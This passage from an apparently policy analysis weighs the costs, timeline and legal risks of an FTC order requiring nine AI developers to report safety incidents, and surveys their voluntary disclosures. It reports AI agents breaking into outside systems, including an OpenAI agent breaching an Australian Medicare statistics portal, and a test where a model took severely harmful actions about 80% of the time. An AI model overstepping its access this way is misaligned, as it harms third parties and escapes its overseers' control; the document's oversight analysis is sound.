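| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 9 |
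| Hours per company | 333 (published) | 3,000 (assumed) |
| Hourly rate | $125 (published) | $400 (assumed, for engineers and outside lawyers) |
| Staff cost | About $375,000 | $10.8 million |
| AI model's time for searching transcripts | None (assumes the search is finished) | About $8.3 million (assumes 9.2 million transcripts per company at 10 cents each) |
| Total | About $375,000 | About $19 million |

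The 9.2 million is the number of transcripts Claude reviewed in Anthropic's second scan, and the 10 cents is a guess. The true total is probably nearer the low end for a company that has already searched its records, as Anthropic has, and nearer the high end for one starting from nothing. Even the high figure is about $2.1 million per company, which would not seriously disrupt a business that spends billions on chips. It might be a serious burden for the smaller laboratory, and staff could reasonably give that company more time.

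### How long it would take

Assume that the commissioners vote and the orders go out on 15 January 2027.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers arrive | 1 March 2027 | Mid-April 2027, after an extension |
| Selected transcripts arrive | Mid-April 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |
| FTC publishes its first findings | July 2027 | October 2030 |

The publication dates are based on the fastest and slowest recent studies, which took six and 45 months to produce findings. A middle estimate is January 2028, based on the 12-month study of AI partnerships. Findings published in October 2030 would describe models nearly four years old, so the commissioners should ask for an interim report when they approve the study.

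The public's wait for the answers matters less if officials use them sooner. From March 2027, staff could compare how the nine companies search for incidents and investigate any company whose public claims did not match its records.

### If the plan changes

Adding a tenth company would delay the answers by more than four months. If the FTC published its first notice on 15 January, sent the questions to OIRA ten days after the 60-day comment period and waited the full 60 days for approval, it could issue the orders on 25 May. Answers would arrive on 9 July instead of 1 March. OIRA could also demand changes or refuse approval. An agency that accepts this delay might as well survey 20 or 30 developers, and approval would remove the argument about whether nine companies make up an industry.

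Sending the tenth company a different questionnaire would be quicker. If the tenth were a cloud provider, for example, the FTC could ask about rented computing power, which the other nine orders would not mention. For a larger group, the Commerce Department might be faster than the FTC, because in 2024 it planned to collect AI reports under its existing clearance for industrial base surveys.

If one company refuses, the FTC should not wait for it. Staff would send a notice of default on, say, 8 March, and daily fines would start on 7 April. At the 2025 rate, they would total about $188,000 by the end of the year, which is more than four times the low estimate of the company's cost of answering but less than a tenth of the high estimate. A company facing the high figure might decide that refusing was cheaper, so the government would have to sue. Questions 1 to 4 should easily pass the *Morton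 Salt* test. The company would probably fight hardest over question 6, and the FTC could postpone that question to get a quicker ruling on the rest.

A lawsuit could take years, as the Line of Business litigation did. In the meantime the FTC could publish findings on the other eight companies, but if the one that refused had the worst record, their totals would make the industry look better than it is. To question the refusing company's outside evaluator, staff would need to write different questions or use a civil investigative demand, because sending the same questions would bring the number of recipients to ten.

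Monthly reports would be much harder to defend. The FTC demanded them from coal and steel companies in the 1920s, but the Supreme Court never decided whether the FTC had that power. If a court treated a permanent monthly duty as a regulation, the order would need Paperwork Reduction Act clearance even with nine recipients, and OIRA would ask why quarterly reports were not enough.

The extra expense of monthly updates would be moderate. Assuming each update took 40 hours, nine companies would spend 4,320 hours a year, or $540,000 at NHTSA's rate. The better plan is a single order for four quarterly reports covering 2027, with incident counts broken down by month. The FTC would see the same pattern a little later.

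### What the same companies publish voluntarily

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its break-ins and a shorter report on less serious incidents. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Other disclosures came late or under pressure. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's three break-ins and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then sent the news to a general public inbox. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of these cases, but the European Union's AI Office judged OpenAI's account of it insufficient and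 opened an investigation.

An order would probably not uncover many more serious incidents at Anthropic, whose wider search found none of similar or greater severity. The gain would come mainly from the other companies. Of the other eight, only OpenAI appears in Mills's report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation. Sworn answers to question 2 from the rest would show whether they had found little or had barely looked. The order would also produce the first figures that outsiders could compare across companies. Each company now decides what counts as an incident and how much to describe.

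The public probably needs only counts for most of those tens of thousands of incidents. Mills's sources said the total included failed attempts and tests designed to make models misbehave, and that most incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Voluntary reports have some advantages over compelled answers. Anthropic published three between 30 July and 9 October, faster than the FTC could publish anything, and also ran new experiments. In a simulated version of one break-in, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The six questions would not produce such findings, because they cover only tests the companies have already run. If lawyers started reviewing every new experiment as possible evidence, a company might run fewer or publish less. The FTC could reduce that risk by accepting published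 reports wherever they answered a question and asking only for what the company had left out.
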